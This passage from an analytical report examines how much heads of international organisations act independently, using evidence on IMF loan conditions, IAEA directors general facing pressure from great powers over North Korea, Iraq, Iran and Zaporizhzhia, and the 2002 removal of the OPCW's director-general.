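The usual remedy is to remove whatever changed for everybody in a given year. If every borrower received stricter conditions in 1998 because of the Asian crisis, a researcher can subtract the average for 1998 and look at what is left. This does not work for heads, because all borrowers have the same managing director at the same time, so subtracting the year's average would also subtract most of the managing director's effect. Copelovitch and Rickard therefore adjusted only for a smooth trend over time and a list of economic conditions. Their method would attribute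 any other abrupt change between one head's term and the next to the head.

They tried to get round this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect who becomes head but should have no other effect on loans. The analysis then uses only the differences between heads that come from those factors. They used four: the politics of the governments of the IMF's five largest shareholders, whether the previous head was French, how long that head had served, and the number of banking crises in the world a year earlier. Heads were further to the right when the large shareholders' governments were, and further to the left after many banking crises. The analysis again linked a left-leaning head to fewer labour conditions, and Copelovitch and Rickard concluded that the managing director has some influence independent of the major shareholders.

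That conclusion assumes that the politics of the large shareholders affect loans only through the choice of head, which is hard to accept. Those governments also vote on the loans and talk to the staff, so a right-wing American or German government could push for labour reforms directly. Banking crises could also change what the IMF asks for, whoever is in charge. The instruments passed a standard test of whether they agree with one another, but instruments that share the same flaw can pass it. The estimated effect is also too large to believe. Moving from Lagarde's score to Camdessus's would cut labour conditions by about 2.3 per loan, but the average loan had only one.

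Members sometimes don't control when a head leaves. Strauss-Kahn resigned in May 2011 over an allegation of sexual assault, which had nothing to do with loan conditions. But his deputy, John Lipsky, then ran the IMF for only seven weeks, during which the board approved one loan, to Portugal, on terms negotiated under Strauss-Kahn. Loans under his successor, Lagarde, had on average more than twice the weighted labour conditions of his. However, the sample ends in 2012, so nearly all of her loans date from the worst of the euro crisis, and governments chose her deliberately even though they hadn't chosen when the post would open.

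The effect of changing the person in charge is easiest to isolate when the post rotates on a fixed schedule. The presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, passes from one country to the next in an order that governments set years ahead. Carnegie and Marinov, in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (2017), found that developing countries receive considerably more EU aid when their former coloniser holds the presidency. Since no government could time its turn to suit an aid decision, holding the presidency probably caused the increase. But a minister who chairs the Council openly serves a national government, which the head of an international body is not supposed to do. The finding is therefore better evidence of an office's power over an agenda than of a director-general's influence.

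### Officials who move from country to country

The IMF has only one head at a time, but each borrower has a "mission chief", who leads the team that negotiates the loan and drafts its conditions. The executive board approves the conditions and rarely redrafts them. Mission chiefs usually work on a country for two or three years before being assigned to another, so a researcher can see whether the same person is strict everywhere.

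*Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) estimates how much individual mission chiefs influenced loan conditions, using data on 835 chiefs and more than 15,000 conditions between 1980 and 2016. Economists developed its method to study courts, where some judges regularly give longer sentences than others for similar crimes. Lang and colleagues calculated how far the number of conditions in each country differed from what its history, its economy and the year would suggest. They then used each chief's record in other countries to predict the conditions on the current loan. One chief worked on Jamaica, then Chile, then Argentina, and they predicted Argentina's conditions from the other two so that Argentina's own problems weren't mistaken for the chief's habits.

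A chief whose record elsewhere was one standard deviation stricter than average, meaning clearly but not extremely strict, set 6–7% more conditions, or about two extra in a typical programme. The effect varied by subject:

- Conditions that raised taxes increased by 12.7% when the chief's tendency to demand them was one standard deviation higher.
- Conditions that widened the role of markets, such as privatisation, increased by 5.3%.
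- Social and labour conditions increased by about 8%.
- Conditions on debt, the financial sector and foreign trade did not change significantly, and neither did limits on public spending.

The subjects on which the staff had no effect are mostly routine ones that appear in nearly every programme in a standard form. So the staff had the most influence over the parts that the IMF does not require in every programme.

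Haiti's programme, for example, had no market reforms in 2006, under a chief whose record leaned left. A right-leaning chief took over in 2007 and immediately added five privatisation conditions, covering the port, an industrial park, the telephone company and a bank. A left-leaning successor kept one in 2008 and none in 2009. The managing director changed once in this period, from de Rato to Strauss-Kahn in late 2007. The turn to privatisation came under de Rato, who has the highest left-wing score, so it does not fit an explanation based on the head's politics.

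Lang and colleagues also report that knowing who the mission chief was raises the share of variation in conditions that they can explain from 44.4% to 60.9%. That increase probably greatly overstates the chiefs' influence, because adding a separate variable for each of so many officials will always explain some of the variation, even if the officials have no influence. Predictions based on a chief's record in other countries avoid this problem, so the 6–7% is a better guide. It may even be too low, because a record on two or three other countries is a noisy measure of a chief's tendencies.

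The main threat to the result is that the IMF might send strict officials to countries that need strict programmes. Lang and colleagues checked whether a country's economic and political situation predicted the leanings of its next chief, and found that it did not. Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, argue that assignments at the IMF and World Bank are not random, because managers want to send their best people to the most important member states. This probably biases the result only a little, because a country's importance changes slowly and Lang and colleagues compare each country mainly with itself at other times. The bias would be larger if the IMF reassigned its toughest negotiators as crises broke out.

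The head appoints the department directors who choose the mission chiefs, so this also gives a rough idea of what a head could achieve through staffing alone. Replacing every chief with one who was a standard deviation stricter would add about two conditions to each programme, and no managing director could do that within a single term. The head can also change the instructions that all chiefs follow, which this comparison does not measure. Still, the effect is small beside the 78% cut in labour conditions, which is a reason to suspect that some of the managing director's apparent influence was due to the circumstances of the time.

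### What investors expect from an appointment

Another approach is to look at how investors react to appointments. Kennard and Stanescu (2020), in *Do International Bureaucrats Matter?*, used an event study of IMF appointments, comparing prices shortly before and after the news. If investors thought that member states decided everything, the price of government debt should not react to who was joining the Fund. Kennard and Stanescu found strong and consistent evidence that the officials matter to markets, and concluded that governments have handed over some decisions.

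The great strength of an event study is its short window, since political and economic conditions rarely change much in a few days. But it cannot fully separate the head's influence from that of the states, because investors also learn from an appointment what the governments that agreed on it want, and prices might move for that reason alone. Prices also don't show whether investors turned out to be right. If everybody expected the appointment, prices will have moved earlier and an event study will miss the effect.

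*Do Markets Care Who Chairs the Central Bank?* applied the same method to the appointment of central bank governors in 15 countries. Exchange rates and bond yields reacted significantly to unexpected appointments, and the direction depended on who was appointed. This makes it unlikely that markets simply dislike change. The reaction to new chairs of the US Federal Reserve was unusually strong. But a central bank governor can help set interest rates within weeks, and most heads of international organisations have far less direct power.

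### Whose nationals get the jobs

A head's effect on staffing is easier to study than the managing director's effect on loan conditions. An agency employs people from many countries at once, and only one or two of those countries can have a national as head or deputy head, so researchers can compare countries within a single year, which they can't do for loans. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, including the WHO and the IAEA, a country with a national in one of these positions had about 4% more professional staff a year later than it would otherwise have had. That means about 104 professionals in an agency instead of 100, or about 120 if the advantage lasted for five years.

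In the years before the appointment, the number of professional staff from the head's country grew no faster than its own past and the general trend would predict. The gain came only after the head took office, which suggests that the appointment caused it and was not just the last step in a rise already under way. Clerical and support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, did not increase in the same way.

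It is less certain that the head did the favouring, because countries also gave the agencies more voluntary money when they held a senior post, and donors often get a say in who works on the programmes they pay for. Some candidates' governments promise extra money during the campaign. Countries may therefore have partly bought their gain in posts. The figures also combine heads with their deputies, so they do not show what a head alone can do. The advantage weakened for rich countries after 2010, but only then became statistically significant for developing countries.

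The nationality of an agency's staff can also change without changing its priorities. An agency could hire twenty more people from the head's country and still inspect the same sites. Nationality could plausibly affect priorities, because professional staff draft the reports and programmes, and the evidence on mission chiefs shows that it matters who does the drafting. But that evidence concerns personal economic views, which vary a great deal among people of the same nationality.

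### Heads compared with powerful members

American influence over IMF conditions is easier to measure than the managing director's, because the United States cares much more about some borrowers than others in any given year. Stone studied loans between 1992 and 2002, counting how many of 19 policy areas the conditions covered. He used American foreign aid as a sign of how much a borrower mattered to the United States. On paper, the managing director has great control over a loan, since the board cannot amend the proposal and almost always approves it unanimously. Stone argues that the United States, with about 17% of the votes, gains its influence by getting involved before the proposal reaches the board.

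He found that the United States does this selectively. Borrowers that received more American aid got narrower conditions only if they were at least as financially vulnerable as average, and so had reason to ask for help. In vulnerable countries with capable governments, one standard deviation more aid cut the number of policy areas the conditions covered by a third. Countries that received American aid were also 39% more likely to have a programme approved, while aid from other rich countries made no visible difference. Aid is not random either, and may reflect other things about a country that make the IMF lenient. But it would be hard to explain why those things matter only when the country is in trouble.

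| What differs | What changes | Estimated size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A managing director with Camdessus's score instead of Lagarde's (Copelovitch and Rickard) | Number of labour conditions | 78% fewer | Only six heads |
| A mission chief one standard deviation stricter (Lang and colleagues) | Number of all conditions | 6–7% more | The IMF may match chiefs to countries |
| One standard deviation more American aid, for a vulnerable borrower with a capable government (Stone) | Number of policy areas covered | One third fewer | Aid may reflect other ties |

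The first row has the largest percentage but is the least reliable, and it amounts to about one condition per loan. The American effect removes whole policy areas from a programme. A borrower would therefore gain far more from Washington's support than from a sympathetic managing director, at least in a crisis that Washington cares about.

In most loans, though, the United States has no strong view, which leaves room for officials' own preferences. Lang and colleagues divided the borrowers by how often they voted with the United States at the UN. In the half that voted with it least, each standard deviation in the mission chief's leanings had a significant effect of about 12%. In the other half, the estimated effect was 6–7% and not significant. The staff's leanings may well matter less for American allies, but the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its own standard error. The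 results therefore do not establish the paper's conclusion that personal views matter only where American interests are not at stake.

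## What have heads done when a powerful member pressed them?

Heads of the International Atomic Energy Agency, working under the same statute, have several times been inclined to give one answer when a great power wanted another. Loan records cannot show what a head does in that situation. Hans Blix of Sweden ran the agency from 1981 to 1997, Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt until 2009, and Yukiya Amano of Japan until he died in office in 2019. Rafael Grossi of Argentina took over that December.

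Rauf (2019), who worked on verification policy under both ElBaradei and Amano, argues in *The IAEA* that the director general takes direction from the Board on policy, money and management, but not on whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement. In a crisis, then, the head decides when to report, how to word the report, how publicly to speak and what to ask the Board for.

### Blix and the two sites in North Korea

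Blix had a failure to make up for, because Iraq had run a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while his inspectors were visiting its declared sites. They discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. In February 1992 he got the Board to confirm that the agency could demand special inspections at places a state had not declared. North Korea soon gave him a reason to use this power. It opened its nuclear sites to inspectors that year and admitted to having separated a tiny amount of plutonium, the material for one kind of bomb, but the agency's analysis pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared. Two buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex seemed to hold waste that could settle the matter. Time's *Bomb Brigades* described an agency hoping to avoid a second embarrassment.

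Blix escalated slowly. By the IAEA's account, he first asked for an informal visit by officials, because a special inspection was "a measure never before taken vis-à-vis an undeclared site". On 9 January 1993 he told North Korea that he might have to use the special inspection articles of its agreement. A mission to Pyongyang repeated the message on 20–22 January, and he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February. Blix later reported to the United Nations that North Korea had agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but had refused access to the sites.

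He then took the case to the Board with American satellite pictures. A former inspector recalled in an interview with PNNL, an American government laboratory, that the pictures showed the waste area before and after somebody covered it with earth and planted trees. The pictures persuaded the Board, which backed the request on 25 February. North Korea announced in March that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

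The samples would have shown a discrepancy under any director general, and it was the Board that made the finding of non-compliance. Blix's own choices were to demand a new kind of inspection after softer attempts had failed, and to show the other members intelligence pictures supplied by one of them. Showing the pictures was risky because the member that supplies pictures also decides which ones to supply. In this case, they supported what the agency had already measured itself.

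The request still failed. In May 1994 Blix warned the UN that his inspectors might soon be unable to tell whether North Korea had diverted plutonium from a reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported that some Security Council members wanted to threaten sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed that October to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The inspection of the two sites would wait until much of the reactors' construction was complete, and it never took place. Washington had supported Blix's demand while it was useful, then postponed it when a freeze looked more valuable. Blix had put the two sites on the Security Council's agenda, but he had no say in what the United States would accept instead. Neither ElBaradei nor Amano ever demanded a special inspection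 of an unwilling state.

### ElBaradei and Iraq

In early 2003 the pressure came from the United States, the agency's most powerful member. In January President Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa and tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. ElBaradei's inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution. By mid-February they had carried out 177 inspections at 125 locations, according to ElBaradei's statement to the Council, *Nuclear agency continues its search* (2003).

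On 7 March he told the Council that the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, as a United Nations summary of the meeting records. He went through the American claims one at a time:

- Iraq said it wanted the tubes to copy a rocket of 81 millimetres in diameter. Inspectors had studied documents and visited the workshops. They found nothing to contradict this, and thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for centrifuges.
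- Iraq had also bought magnets. Centrifuge specialists checked the ones it had declared and found that none would work directly in a centrifuge bearing.
- The uranium claim rested on letters that appeared to show a sale by Niger. The agency compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with outside experts, that they were not authentic.

ElBaradei said that Iraq had become forthcoming in the previous three weeks, "possibly as a result of ever-increasing pressure by the international community" (PBS, 2003).

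Any competent head would have received these findings. ElBaradei chose to say at an open meeting, with an invasion probably days away, that the letters were not authentic. He could have told the American and British governments privately. Blix spoke at the same meeting as head of a separate UN commission on Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. He reported progress, left many questions open and asked for some months more. ElBaradei could be more definite than Blix because nuclear work leaves measurable traces, so the difference between them need not reflect temperament.

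Vice-President Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. ElBaradei did not change his findings under pressure, but the United States went ahead with the invasion on 20 March. The American-led teams that later searched Iraq found no revived nuclear programme, yet ElBaradei still had little influence over what followed. UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* records his argument that the agency was still the only organisation with the legal power to verify Iraq's nuclear activities, but the occupying powers let his inspectors back only for narrow tasks.

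### ElBaradei and Iran

Iran was a harder case for ElBaradei, because inspectors found breaches there. In February 2003, five months after the agency learned of Iran's secret fuel work, he visited a pilot centrifuge plant there, as he told the Board in his *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (2003). In November he reported that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years, but that the agency had so far found no evidence linking this work to a weapons programme. American officials were furious that he said this, because they wanted the Board to send the case to the Security Council at once.

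He chose the wording, but governments were mostly responsible for the delay that followed. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a referral either. The Board found non-compliance only in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, after those talks had broken down. A harsher report in 2003 would have embarrassed the Europeans but probably would not have changed their position.

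ElBaradei went further in 2007. The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but he said publicly that this demand was out of date because Iran had already learned how to enrich, and that it would be better to limit the work than to insist on ending it. Several Western governments protested. That August his officials agreed a plan with Iran to resolve the agency's open questions one by one, and Western diplomats complained that Iran would use it to delay further sanctions.

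He may well have been right about enrichment, since the 2015 nuclear agreement allowed Iran to continue it within limits. But it was for the Council to decide whether Iran should be allowed to enrich, and his inspectors could not settle that question by measurement. He had kept to what his agency could check on Iraq, but his view on enrichment was a political opinion with the authority of his office behind it.

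### The fight over a third term

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in November 2005, and the Bush administration wanted him out. The threat was credible because in 2002 the United States had persuaded the members of the chemical weapons watchdog to dismiss their director-general. At the IAEA, it tried to block ElBaradei's reappointment rather than have him dismissed. American officials argued that heads of UN bodies should serve no more than two terms. The *Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that they had also been listening to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for something to use against him. The officials sounded out possible rivals, including Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, but none of them stood.

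The voting rule made this difficult. The Board appoints a director general by two-thirds of the members voting, so if all 35 vote, 12 can block a candidate. The United States needed 11 partners and never found them. After ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, in June 2005, the United States dropped its objection, and the Board reappointed him by consensus. It is not publicly known whether he gave her anything in return.

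Rauf says that the 2005 Nobel Peace Prize vindicated ElBaradei, who shared it with the agency. The prize came four months after his reappointment, so it cannot have helped him keep the job. His record on Iraq probably helped. In October 2004, just before Washington began looking for a replacement, American-led searchers had confirmed that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme. A government that joined the campaign against him would have seemed to be punishing him for being right.

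Later events suggest that the United States cared less about the two-term principle than about who held the post. According to Rauf, the finalists to succeed ElBaradei in 2009, including Amano, promised to serve only two terms, and the United States raised the idea of a formal limit that July. The members then shelved it. When Amano began a third term in 2017, the Board, on which the United States sits, did not object.

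### Did Amano correct his predecessor or lean towards Washington?

Amano had been Japan's ambassador in Vienna. He won in July 2009, after several rounds of voting, by 23 votes to 11 with one abstention, exactly the two-thirds he needed. Western governments mostly supported him, while many developing countries preferred Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa.

There is unusually direct evidence that Amano leaned towards Washington. In an October 2009 cable released by WikiLeaks in 2010, an American diplomat in Vienna reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. An earlier cable noted how closely his priorities matched American ones and described the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking.

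The cables are weaker evidence of what he later did, because new appointees tell powerful governments what they want to hear and diplomats have reasons to report home that a meeting went well. Amano also told the Americans that he would have to make concessions to developing countries and be seen as fair-minded.

Amano did soon act differently from ElBaradei. In February 2010, less than three months after taking over, he reported concern that Iran might have worked on a nuclear warhead for a missile, and might still be doing so. ElBaradei had avoided saying this so bluntly. In November 2011 Amano attached a long annex on possible weapons work to his regular report. It described an organised programme up to the end of 2003, including research on detonators and computer modelling of explosions, and indications that some work had continued. Ten days later the Board voted 32 to 2 to express deep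 and increasing concern.

Former agency officials, including the American inspector Robert Kelley, objected that much of this was old and that a good part of it came from governments hostile to Iran. The agency had gathered some of the material itself, and more than ten member states had supplied the rest. The agency could check much of it for consistency but could not measure it the way it could measure the samples from North Korea. The timing also suited Washington, which was seeking support for tougher sanctions.

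In Amano's defense, the secretariat had collected most of the material under ElBaradei, who thought the agency had not verified it well enough to publish. In 2009 France and Israel had accused ElBaradei of holding it back. If the statute gives the Board the decision, a head who withholds a file because members might misuse it is arguably making part of that decision for them. Amano presented himself as the manager of a technical agency, and he did not repeat ElBaradei's public advice on what the powers should offer Iran.

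Later evidence mostly supported the annex on Iran's past work but not on its current work. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, that some work continued afterwards, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009. The accusation that Amano manufactured a case therefore fails. But anyone who took his 2010 phrase about possible current work as a finding was misled.

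The better test of Amano's independence came when Washington wanted something his inspectors could not support, and he did not simply go along. After the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018, he continued to report that Iran was keeping its commitments until Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019. When Israel publicised an archive of Iranian documents in 2018 and pressed him to act on it, he replied that the agency did not take information at face value.

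Amano probably shared much of the American view of Iran, which showed in what he emphasized and chose to publish, but he does not seem to have altered measurements. If he accommodated the United States, in the sense of giving way on matters that the mandate left open, he did so where the evidence was ambiguous.

### Grossi at Zaporizhzhia

Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. The Board condemned the seizure and called on Russia to leave. Grossi could have just passed on those resolutions, but he led a team across the front line that September and left inspectors at the plant, where the agency has since kept staff in rotation. No safeguards agreement required the mission, and it needed the consent of both Ukraine and Russia. It is the clearest case in the agency's recent history of a head moving staff and public attention to something new.

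Keeping Russia's consent has limited what Grossi says. He has declined to say who was responsible for particular attacks on the plant, which leaves the Board to assign blame and protects his inspectors' access. Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, calls the agency's approach "practical non-intervention" in an interview with Digges (2026), *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*. The inspectors have not made the plant safe. In November 2026 it lost all outside power, which it needs to cool its reactors and spent fuel, for the 27th time in the war. But without the inspectors, the world would have to rely on the two armies' accounts of what was happening there.

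Another dispute that month concerned an appointment that was entirely within Grossi's power. On 16 November, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026), he told the Board that he intended to make Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, one of his deputies, in charge of the department of nuclear energy. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov for his part in efforts to legitimise the seizure of the plant, and his regulator has issued Russian licences for three of the plant's six reactors. Ukraine demanded that Grossi reverse the decision, and the European Union said it regretted it. Grossi answered that "when I appoint somebody, I'm not appointing a country", and pointed to Ferapontov's expertise. By early December he had not reversed the decision.

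### Grossi and Iran

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive report on Iran, and he delivered it at the end of May 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed the main enrichment plants. Within days of Israel's attack, Grossi said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The Board had set the subject of his report and roughly when it would come, but Grossi chose its wording and chose to make that statement while the bombing continued.

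Iran has blamed Grossi ever since. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said that an institution created for peace should not help justify war, according to Dunya News' *Iran slams IAEA chief over alleged political interference as tensions escalate* (2026). In November its mission in Vienna accused him of a double standard over attacks on nuclear sites, according to *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026) from Press TV, which the Iranian state owns. The agency says its reports follow from its technical mandate.

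The first accusation is weak. Israel and the United States did not need Grossi's permission, just as the United States did not need ElBaradei's in 2003, and a head who suppressed a true finding because a member might exploit it would be doing what critics accused ElBaradei of in 2009. The second accusation is stronger, because although Grossi has said many times that nobody should attack nuclear sites, he has been far more specific about what Iran must do than about who bombed it.

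Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. In September Grossi called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern" (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA's Grossi*). In October he told the Security Council that access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At the Board's November meeting, he reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nobody outside Iran knows what has happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade.

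At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany supported their demands with Grossi's statement that no technical reason prevented access. But Iran objects that its attackers might return, which is not a technical reason. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring meant blaming the victim, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported. Grossi's statement may have been accurate, but by answering only the technical question he strengthened the four countries' case.

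### A director general who is also a candidate

Throughout, Grossi has been running for UN secretary-general without giving up his post. A candidate needs the Security Council's recommendation, which takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. Those five governments are also among those most affected by what he says about Iran and Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's foreign minister mentioned the candidacy when he attacked the Ferapontov appointment, which Grossi proposed four days before one of the Council's trial votes.

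The model of the five-member board gave no single answer for a head whom members on opposite sides can all block, but such a head's safest course is probably to offend none of them. The note of 16 November fits that prediction, because it proposed an American for another deputy's post alongside the Russian. But it fits ordinary practice just as well, since Ferapontov's predecessor was also Russian. Grossi had suspended that predecessor in September over an ethics investigation, which did not favour Moscow.

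It is also unclear whether ambition has affected his wording. He was already refusing to name attackers at Zaporizhzhia in 2022, years before the race. In June 2026 he told journalists that a secretary-general is there to solve problems and is not a judge, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026). He has run the agency that way, so he may simply believe it. His firmness towards Iran pleases three of the five permanent members and probably annoys the other two. His approach does not seem to have made him the favourite. Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) reported that every candidate faced opposition from at least two permanent members on 20 November. Ten days later, Goldberg (2026), in *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing*, saw a two-way race emerging between two other people.

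The stronger objection to the candidacy is that it makes every decision suspect. Grossi says he would keep his independence as secretary-general, as he does now. Neither Ukraine nor Iran has any way to check this, and if an appointment or a sentence in a report pleases a permanent member, he cannot prove that he would have made the same choice otherwise. An inspection agency depends on states accepting findings they dislike, so the suspicion damages the agency even if it is false.

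### When resistance held

| Episode | The agency's own evidence | Position of other powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blix on North Korea, 1993–94 | Strong on plutonium | Mostly supportive until the American deal | Finding stood, no inspection |
| ElBaradei on Iraq, 2003 | Strong, with wide access | Divided over the war | Finding stood, war went ahead |
| ElBaradei's reappointment, 2005 | Recently proved right on Iraq | Too few joined the United States | He stayed |
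| Amano on Iran's compliance, 2018–19 | Strong, with cameras and frequent visits | Most opposed the American withdrawal | Finding stood, withdrawal went ahead |
| Grossi on Iran, from June 2025 | Largely lost | Divided | Still no access to the bombed sites |

The most important condition for withstanding pressure seems to be that the agency has its own evidence. Whenever one of these heads contradicted a great power on a matter of fact and was able to stick to it, his staff had measured something themselves. The head's independence therefore depends partly on the inspected state. When Iran shut the inspectors out, it also weakened the one official who could credibly contradict exaggerated claims about its programme.

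Division among the great powers also helped heads resist pressure. In 2005 the United States needed 11 partners and could not find them, and in 2018 the European governments wanted Amano to keep reporting that Iran was complying. In 1994, by contrast, no major power insisted on inspecting the two North Korean sites once Washington had secured its freeze, and Blix's demand lapsed.

The length of a head's term seems to matter less than whether the head still wants something that a member can withhold. ElBaradei contradicted Washington in 2003 with more than two and a half years left in his term, but he later sought another, so he had something to lose. Amano was in a third term in 2018 and had little left to ask for. Grossi's term runs until December 2027, yet he wants a job that five governments can deny him. Public standing probably helped ElBaradei in 2005, but he owed most of it to having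 had good evidence in 2003, so these cases cannot separate the effect of standing from that of evidence.

Four heads are far too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Governments also chose all four, so Amano's blunter wording on Iran, for example, may partly reflect a Board that wanted it. His narrow victory makes this less likely, since with one vote fewer he would have fallen short even though the members held the same views. But nobody knows how Minty would have written the same reports.

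The record also over-represents quarrels that became public. If a head softens a paragraph after a telephone call and nobody leaks the call, the episode looks like agreement. The cables that damage Amano's reputation are public because WikiLeaks happened to obtain files from that period, and the equivalent papers on Blix or Grossi might look no better.

Most of these disputes were about what the agency found and said, and much less about how it used its staff and money. Safeguards agreements determine most inspections, whoever is in charge. Zaporizhzhia is the main exception. Grossi sent staff there without any great power asking him to, though he needed Russia's permission.

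## How do powerful members remove, block or weaken a head?

In 2002 the United States got the head of the chemical weapons watchdog, the OPCW, dismissed with 48 votes in favour, but in 2005 it failed to block ElBaradei's third term at the IAEA. Dismissal is the most direct method, but a powerful member can also refuse the head a second term, back a rival, stop dealing with the head, stop funding the organisation, or punish officials personally. Replacing the head has often changed an organisation's work less than the member hoped.

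### Dismissal: Bustani at the chemical weapons watchdog

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000, a year early, the members reappointed him by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, and a paper with about thirty complaints followed a week later.

In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American ambassador, Mahley (2002), accused him of deficit spending, arbitrary decisions about staff and disdain for the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-state board. The complaint about money had some substance. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the secretariat had overestimated its income and underestimated its staff costs. It ran a deficit of $2.8 million in 2000 and carried out only 200 of the 293 inspections planned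 for 2001. But part of the missing income was late payments from members. States with chemical weapons must reimburse the OPCW for some inspections, and in June 2002 they owed it more than $2 million, including $1.4 million from the United States.

Bustani believed his real offence was his independence. In his *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he told OPCW members that he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had tried to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Joining the treaty would have opened Iraq to his inspectors while Washington was making its case against Saddam Hussein.

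John Bolton, the under-secretary of state who ran the campaign, said in 2003 that Iraq was irrelevant to Bustani's responsibilities. His former deputy Avis Bohlen told the Associated Press in 2005 that the Iraq initiative made Bolton decide Bustani "had to go". Ralph Earle, another retired American official, remembered mismanagement and a big ego, but he and Bohlen agreed that recruiting new members was part of Bustani's job. Washington probably had real grievances about money and consultation, but Iraq led it to campaign for his removal.

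The United States paid about 22% of the OPCW's dues. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (2002), a set of unsigned notes, records Mahley telling American employees that all American funding would stop if Bustani stayed. According to the notes, the European Union had already asked Bustani to resign for the good of the organisation, because the Americans would not give way. The threat did not persuade Bustani to resign, but it seems to have swayed members who had no quarrel with him.

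The Council voted on 22 March and a special session of the Conference, which includes all the members, voted on 22 April:

| | Council | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| For removal | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstained | 18 | 43 |
| Share of votes cast | 77% | 87% |
| Share of all members | 41% | 33% |
| Rule | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

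In the Council, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against the motion to remove Bustani, but the Conference left abstentions out of the count. Under the Council's rule, the United States would have needed votes from 97 of the Conference's 145 members. Many governments wanted neither to defend Bustani nor to offend Washington, and their abstentions made it easier to remove him under the Conference's rule.

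Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over a political decision by its highest organ, the Conference. In 2003 *Judgment No. 2232* rejected this argument, holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political. The tribunal reasoned that fixed terms protect a head's independence, and that letting members end them at will would expose the office to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the head had answered the charges before an independent and impartial body. The Conference had cited only a "lack of confidence", and the tribunal called its reasons extremely vague.

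The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary, 50,000 euros in damages and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had already held the post for a year. The OPCW paid the award, so the ruling cost the United States very little.

The OPCW's help for poorer countries was not cut at first, though Bustani had suggested that his critics wanted this. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Hart, Kuhlau and Simon, 2003) shows that the budget for 2003 rose by 9.9% and spending on cooperation and assistance by 12.4%. Inspections also recovered. Pfirter said in the Arms Control Association's *Interview With Rogelio Pfirter* that the OPCW had carried out its full programme since 2003. Bustani had asked for much of the extra money himself, so the recovery is better evidence of the members' willingness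 to pay than of Pfirter's priorities.

The change in emphasis was smaller. One American complaint was that Bustani played down non-proliferation (work to stop chemical weapons spreading). The word began to appear regularly in OPCW documents under Pfirter, according to IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Iraq initiative lost its purpose when the United States invaded in March 2003, and Iraq joined the treaty only in 2009. Nobody can say whether Iraq would have joined before the invasion if Bustani had stayed.

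### The veto on Boutros-Ghali

Refusing a head a second term is easier to defend than dismissing them, because no head has a right to reappointment. At the United Nations it is also easier to do, since one permanent member of the Security Council can veto a Secretary-General's reappointment.

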